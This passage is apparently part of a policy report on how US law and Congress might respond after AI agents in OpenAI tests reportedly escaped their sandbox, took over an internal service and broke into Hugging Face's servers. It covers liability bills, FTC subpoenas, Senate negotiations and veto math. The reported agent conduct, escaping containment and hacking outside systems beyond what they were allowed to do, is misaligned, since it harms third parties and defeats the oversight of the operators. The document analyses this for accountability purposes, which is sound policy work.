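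Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence, which requires carelessness but not intent. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. Courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face might need to persuade a judge that tampering with its servers amounted to property damage.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and Sam Altman personally. Among other things, Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. If a judge agreed, OpenAI could face a mandatory safety standard before Congress passed one, though the order would bind only OpenAI.

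### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. According to MeriTalk, the bill would extend the federal hacking law to two groups and apply a different test to each.

An operator, the person or company running an agent, would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offense.

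The developer's test is easier to meet because it includes what a company should have known. That is unusual for a crime that can carry a prison sentence, since serious crimes normally require at least awareness of a risk. Murphy wants the crime to apply to individuals and said the bill would force company leaders to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

The operator's test could be hard to apply in court because it isn't clear whether "reckless" describes the agent or the person running it. In law, a person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it, and it isn't obvious how software could do that. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* described Hawley's aim as punishing users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which suggests he meant the person. The bill should say so explicitly.

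OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. As a developer, it knew that its agents might be able to hack, because ExploitGym measures that ability. A case would therefore depend on its safeguards. A prosecutor could point to the June 27 alert, the takeover of an internal service and the quick restart. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the test and repaired the weaknesses it found, and that its safeguards failed because of flaws nobody knew about. A jury might find both accounts plausible, which would make a criminal conviction much harder to obtain than civil damages.

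As an operator, OpenAI would have been in a weaker legal position after July 5, because by then it knew what its agents had done to its own systems. Anthropic's case would be more complicated because Irregular ran the tests with it. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic, Irregular or both operated the agents.

If the Act had been in force that spring, OpenAI would have needed reasonable safeguards from the first test, but it would not have had to report anything by a set date. The threat of prison might have made its managers more cautious about restarting on July 7. Congress can't apply a new criminal law to past conduct, so the Act could affect only later incidents.

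The idea of suing AI companies for unsafe products is older than the break-ins. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. The break-ins probably explain why Hawley's new bill concentrates on hacking.

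### The CLAIM Act and suits by victims

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes its aim as helping people harmed by AI recover damages. Trahan's draft concentrates on victims' lawsuits, whereas the Hawley and Murphy bill mainly extends a criminal statute.

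That would suit the Hugging Face case, in which the victim had taken no part in OpenAI's test. A business that buys an AI service can negotiate over who pays for mistakes, although Dickinson Wright notes that one major provider's terms now make the customer "solely responsible". An outsider whose servers an agent attacks has not agreed to any terms. It may also know much less than the developer about what went wrong, so a useful law would give it the right to sue and help it obtain logs and transcripts.

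The CLAIM Act would have given Hugging Face a better chance of recovering its costs. OpenAI's lawyers might have pressed for better test security in advance, but the act would not have required OpenAI to take any particular step before July 11. The incentive to improve security is probably modest for a company of OpenAI's size, because rebuilding some servers costs little compared with its revenue. It would be much stronger if a break-in harmed thousands of businesses that could all sue.

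*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators on a Senate draft bill wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill might have spared Hugging Face from having to persuade a judge that OpenAI owed it a duty of care.

### What counts as reasonable

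Courts would have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable". A common test comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden (*B*) was less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

As an invented example, suppose checking the repairs for another week would have cost OpenAI $1 million and removed a 10 percent chance of a $20 million break-in. The expected loss would have been $2 million, more than the cost of the delay, so OpenAI should have waited. If the chance had been only 2 percent, the expected loss would have been $400,000 and the restart would look defensible. In practice, nobody knows the probability that an agent will escape, but reports of near misses would help courts and companies estimate it.

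Guidance can make the judgment easier, at least for incidents after October 2026. A victim's lawyer could ask which of the October practices the company had followed. A company that had followed them all could still lose if it had seen a danger they didn't cover.

A mandatory standard would carry more weight in court, because in many states breaking a safety law can be enough to establish carelessness if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Congress could also offer companies a defense for meeting a standard, as Texas does. That would give companies more certainty, but a weak or outdated standard could then protect them from lawsuits by people they had harmed.

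### Lawsuits and disclosure

Anything a company publishes about an incident can help people sue it. OpenAI's August report described warnings in May and June, which a plaintiff could use to show that the company should have known better. Publishing can also help the company, and OpenAI has cited the report in its defense against the California lawsuit. But its lawyers might still advise it to reveal less next time.

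Criminal liability would make the problem worse. An employee who advised colleagues to continue the test after the June 27 alert might talk freely to safety investigators, but not if the same facts could lead to prison. People can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, so investigators might get the company's logs without learning why anyone made the decisions recorded there.

Aviation law deals with this by separating the two processes. Plaintiffs generally can't use the NTSB's final report in a damages case, though they can use the facts its investigators collected. CIRCIA similarly keeps a company's incident report out of court but leaves the underlying records available to plaintiffs. The ROOT CAUSE Act's promise not to assign liability has a similar purpose, but it wouldn't by itself stop a plaintiff from quoting the board's findings.

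A good law for AI could protect the incident report while letting victims obtain the original logs. It could also punish failure to report, so that hiding an incident would be riskier for a company than disclosing it. The protection should not go as far as excusing a company from paying for an incident because it reported it, since developers would then have less reason to prevent the next one.

Companies have already limited what outsiders can see, even without a new liability law. At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and safeguards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the secrecy, but companies also want to protect trade secrets and their reputations.

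### The FTC and Senate inquiries

The FTC's investigation is the most advanced known federal inquiry that can compel evidence. The agency confirmed on September 30 that it had opened an investigation over the summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

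CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on October 14. A source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the FTC requested documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The source said the agency also planned to question top executives and send demands to other companies later.

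These demands could produce the records from May that OpenAI withheld from outside researchers. But the FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, not through a product consumers had bought. The agency also normally keeps such documents confidential, so the public might learn little unless the FTC brings a case. Because the demands came three months after the break-in, they can help establish what happened and perhaps lead to punishment, but they can't provide early warning.

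Alabama has also opened an official inquiry, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly violating consumer protection laws.

In the Senate, Hawley opened his investigation with a letter to Altman on September 9. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless" and asked 16 questions, with answers and records due by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why the tests continued and requested a list of every earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for assessing its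 models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline. A senator's letter doesn't compel a company to answer, although the Senate can follow it with a subpoena. Hawley chairs the subcommittee only until Democrats take control in January, and his successor will decide whether to continue the inquiry.

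## What the next Congress can pass and the president can block

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. From January they can pass an AI safety bill through the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate they will need at least four Republicans, and President Trump can veto the bill if it passes. Democrats will probably start with investigations, because those don't need his signature.

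### The votes needed

By November 24, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Republicans had at least 173 House seats. A race in Minnesota was still undecided, and two in Louisiana were going to runoffs in December.

Most bills need only a simple majority in each house. But senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house.

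| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 or more | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 or more | 28 to 31 |

The last column is based on the optimistic assumption that every member votes and all Democrats agree. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Democratic proposals ranging from NIST standards to a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a national bank's. Senator Sanders would ban superintelligence.

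Four Republican votes look attainable, since Senators Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have both written AI bills. Eleven would be much harder, because those senators would have to override a veto by a president of their own party. Removing one clause from a bill is easier, and almost every Republican senator voted to do that in July 2025, when the Senate took a ten-year block on state AI laws out of the president's budget bill. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that a handful of them had objected that the block would let deepfakes spread and endanger jobs.

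Pending bills, including the FRONTIER Act, lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The 1938 drug law took 257 days. To match that, the president would have to sign an AI law by April 3, 2027, counting from July 20, when OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents.

### President Trump's position

Before the election, the president said that if Republicans lost their majority, he would become "Mr. Veto" and refuse Democrat-led bills, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). The day after the vote, he reminded Congress on X that he still had the veto, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026).

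He has shown no clear sign of softening his position since then. On December 4, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described him as hostile to anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. He still prefers what he calls "self-policing".

His record is less consistent than that suggests, because his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. He may object more to permanent legal duties than to government intervention. If so, he might more readily accept a bill that gave his officials new powers than one that strengthened courts or state regulators. A bill can also become law without his signature if he doesn't veto it within ten days, not counting Sundays, and Congress is still in session.

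In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own legislative framework with five goals: protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with those goals, but could then struggle to convince voters that they had dealt with all their concerns. None of the goals would have required OpenAI to contain its agents or report their escape.

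### What voters said about AI

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll, possibly the same one, in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, voters angry about their electricity bills could have given the same answer as voters worried about escaping AI agents. Data centers may explain much of the result, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

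Candidates who campaigned on AI mostly talked about other risks, mainly job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Prices probably mattered more to voters than any of these. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and that most voters called inflation a hardship. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash.

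Surveys that ask only about AI find broad unease. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". Wiblin cites similar results, without naming the pollster, in which 67 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development, as did almost 80 percent of Republicans. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Giella that 81 percent of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure is weak evidence of how people vote, because few people would tell a pollster they opposed safety.

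These polls all measured opinion only after the break-ins became public, so they can't show that the break-ins changed anyone's mind. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

### Coxon's resignation and the Senate talks

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote on X that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Senators Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota), Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Majority Leader John Thune (R-South Dakota) were then negotiating a safety bill. Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill, according to unnamed sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

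The same week, Anthropic also disclosed its fourth incident, and OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now". Thune and Klobuchar had already worked together on an AI bill, as Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) noted, so the resignation may have revived an existing partnership. Coxon's warning harmed nobody, so it doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It probably carried more weight because AI agents had already broken into real companies. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress.

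On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

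Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl News report that the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company reportedly wanted developers to disclose their models' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to issue injunctions. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the objection is consistent with Anthropic's draft bill, which would leave injunctions to a judge.

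In the most recent public comment on the talks, in late November, Cruz said that bipartisan conversations about next year were under way and that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The three senators had apparently not introduced a bill by early December.

Their bargaining positions will change in January, when Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, is likely to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her October framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, explicitly covers agents that escape from secure test environments. Developers would have to report a loss of control over an agent "promptly," but Congress would need to set a specific deadline to make clear when OpenAI's report would have been due.

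The two parties also disagree about state laws. The September draft would have overridden state AI laws, while National Law Review says Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum. Democrats will have less reason to give up strong state laws once they control both houses, but Republicans may refuse to vote for new federal duties without a concession on preemption.

### Who in Congress would handle AI

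Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a select committee on AI, a special panel for one subject. Senator Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with members from both houses. Standing committees, the permanent panels that write most laws, now share work on AI, and the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two of them.

A single committee could develop expertise and give companies one place to send incident reports. But Congress would first have to create and staff it, and many select committees can hold hearings but cannot send a bill to a vote. The House select committee on climate change, which ran from 2007 to 2011, had to rely on standing committees to write legislation. An AI committee with the same limits could question OpenAI about the July break-in, but it would need other committees to draft a law to prevent another one.

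Incoming chairs have a reason to protect their committees' authority. According to WFTV, Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the idea's specifics, and Sanders did not immediately endorse it. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming House chairs have since lobbied against one, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

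On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer hasn't taken a position on a new committee. His spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests the standing committees will keep leading on AI, at least at first.

House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Its co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress on a response.

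That could help in the first days after an incident, when companies' accounts conflict and few legislators understand the details. But a caucus is an informal group that can't advance a bill or subpoena records, so in July OpenAI could have declined to answer its questions.

### A stand-alone bill

A separate AI safety law could set clear duties and deadlines, but it is the hardest route because the president can veto it. Republican sponsorship doesn't guarantee success. In September the Senate, then under Republican control, blocked Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down.

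Forecasts differ on how much can become law under the threat of a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to favor light regulation that addresses core concerns. National Law Review warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at Saxo Bank quoted by The National, predicts two years of confrontation, oversight and gridlock. Nat Purser works for AVERI, an auditing research institute that supports compulsory audits and so has a stake in the outcome. She told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential" because the public is more engaged and states are passing their own laws.

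Wiblin guesses that changing the president's mind or winning over two thirds of Congress would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. For example, an agent might interrupt services that ordinary people use, or disable critical infrastructure. Eleven Republican senators could then find it riskier to support a veto than to override it.

The resulting law might not be good. Wiblin expects that after a severe incident, many legislators new to the subject would join the debate, and the public might want the companies punished. Advocates who had already drafted a careful bill would have a better chance of influencing the outcome. But Wiblin favors slowing the whole industry down, and a law written in anger might slow it more than the evidence from an escaped agent would justify.

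### Defense and spending bills

Congress can also attach AI rules to a bill it must pass, such as the annual defense bill or a government funding bill. A president who objects to the rules must accept them or veto the whole bill. President Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later, the only override of his first term.

The clause will be hard to get into the bill because a few determined senators can often keep a disputed measure out. In 2024 Cruz and a few other Republicans stopped several AI measures from going into must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Cruz also objected to a widely supported bill to establish what is now CAISI in law. In 2025 the White House tried to add a block on state AI laws to the defense bill. Thune doubted it would get in and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according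 to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*.

Chips are the main AI subject in this winter's defense bill. Both Jeffries and the current speaker, Mike Johnson, support adding export restrictions, and a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset has strengthened their case. Stricter limits on chip exports would not have affected OpenAI's test. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so a reporting duty left out of this one might have to wait until December 2027, 17 months after the break-in.

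Spending bills could help sooner by giving CAISI more money, which Wiblin considers the most obvious thing to ask for. More staff could have helped the center analyze a report from OpenAI, but money alone wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to send one. Congress can also use spending as leverage over federal agencies, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out.

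Another incident would do the most to speed up standards if it happened while negotiators were finishing one of these bills. Party leaders could add a short clause within days, especially if a committee had already agreed on the wording. If the incident happened in January, they would have to find another bill or wait most of a year.

### Narrow measures

A bill that does only one thing gives opponents less to object to. Wiblin sees signs that two thirds of Congress might support protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, mandatory incident reports to Congress, or kill switches, though he is less sure of this than of support for chip controls. National Law Review rates bills on chip controls and children's online safety as the most likely to pass, but neither topic concerns escaped agents.

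A narrow reporting law could still help if it covered near misses and set a short deadline. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report the June takeover before the break-in. California's law already protects some AI employees who report dangers, so a federal whistleblower law would matter most in states without such protection.

Negotiators might copy California's narrow definition of an incident to win votes. A federal law with that definition could pass easily but change little.

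A worse incident would make a reporting duty very hard to oppose, particularly if investigators found that the company had ignored an earlier near miss. But members might then think a narrow bill did too little, and a dispute over a broader one could delay the reporting duty, even though nearly everyone agreed on it.

### Hearings and subpoenas

Oversight is the only route the president can't veto. From January, Democratic committee chairs can choose hearings, request documents and issue subpoenas. They could demand the May records that OpenAI withheld from outside researchers. Wiblin would also ask companies which models they are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests.

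House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. If OpenAI had agreed before the summer and treated the June takeover as an incident, its report would have been due on July 7, the day it let the tests resume. Congress would have had four days to ask questions before agents reached Hugging Face. But the companies can refuse the request, and a committee alone can't make it a standing legal duty.

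A subpoena is binding, but a company can contest it and delay the answer for months. It also mainly obtains records of past events. Closer questioning could make companies more careful about what they promise. WilmerHale advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies might then make more honest pledges, or they might just make fewer.

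Senators can also use confirmation hearings to question nominees for jobs that involve AI, and they can reject some of them. After a more harmful incident, committees would probably summon executives sooner and get answers faster. But if prosecutors were investigating at the same time, some of the most important witnesses might refuse to testify.

### Whether attention will last

Attention to AI safety could easily fade. House Democrats plan to focus their first 100 days on the cost of living, including votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits. They also intend to investigate how the president and his family have grown richer. In an interview reported by CBS News, Jeffries warned that voters would be angry if Congress failed on affordability, health care and immigration. He didn't list AI. The Nvidia scandal is keeping AI in the news, but the focus is on China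 and chips rather than on how developers test their models.

Congress has lost interest before. Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI, including safeguards, and Hickenlooper says there is now "a perception that we haven't done anything". This September, the Senate talks stalled 19 days after senators were close to introducing a bill, while new incidents were still coming to light.

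Even disruption that affects the public directly may not revive interest if nobody can trace it to an AI system. In November, outages hit email, air travel and banking. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by a foreign state, according to Giella. Vice President Vance said, "We don't see a crisis coming down," but added that the government had to be prepared for everything. The outages increased public concern about AI, but legislators had no clear failure by a developer to correct.

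There are also reasons to expect the pressure to last. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety rules. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so states could pass more laws or bring more lawsuits while Congress debates. Phil Aroneanu leads Irreplaceable, a group that has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development. He told the Associated Press that resistance to regulation would eventually "break dramatically", but his campaign depends on people believing that. So far, far too few Republicans have broken with the president on AI to override a veto.
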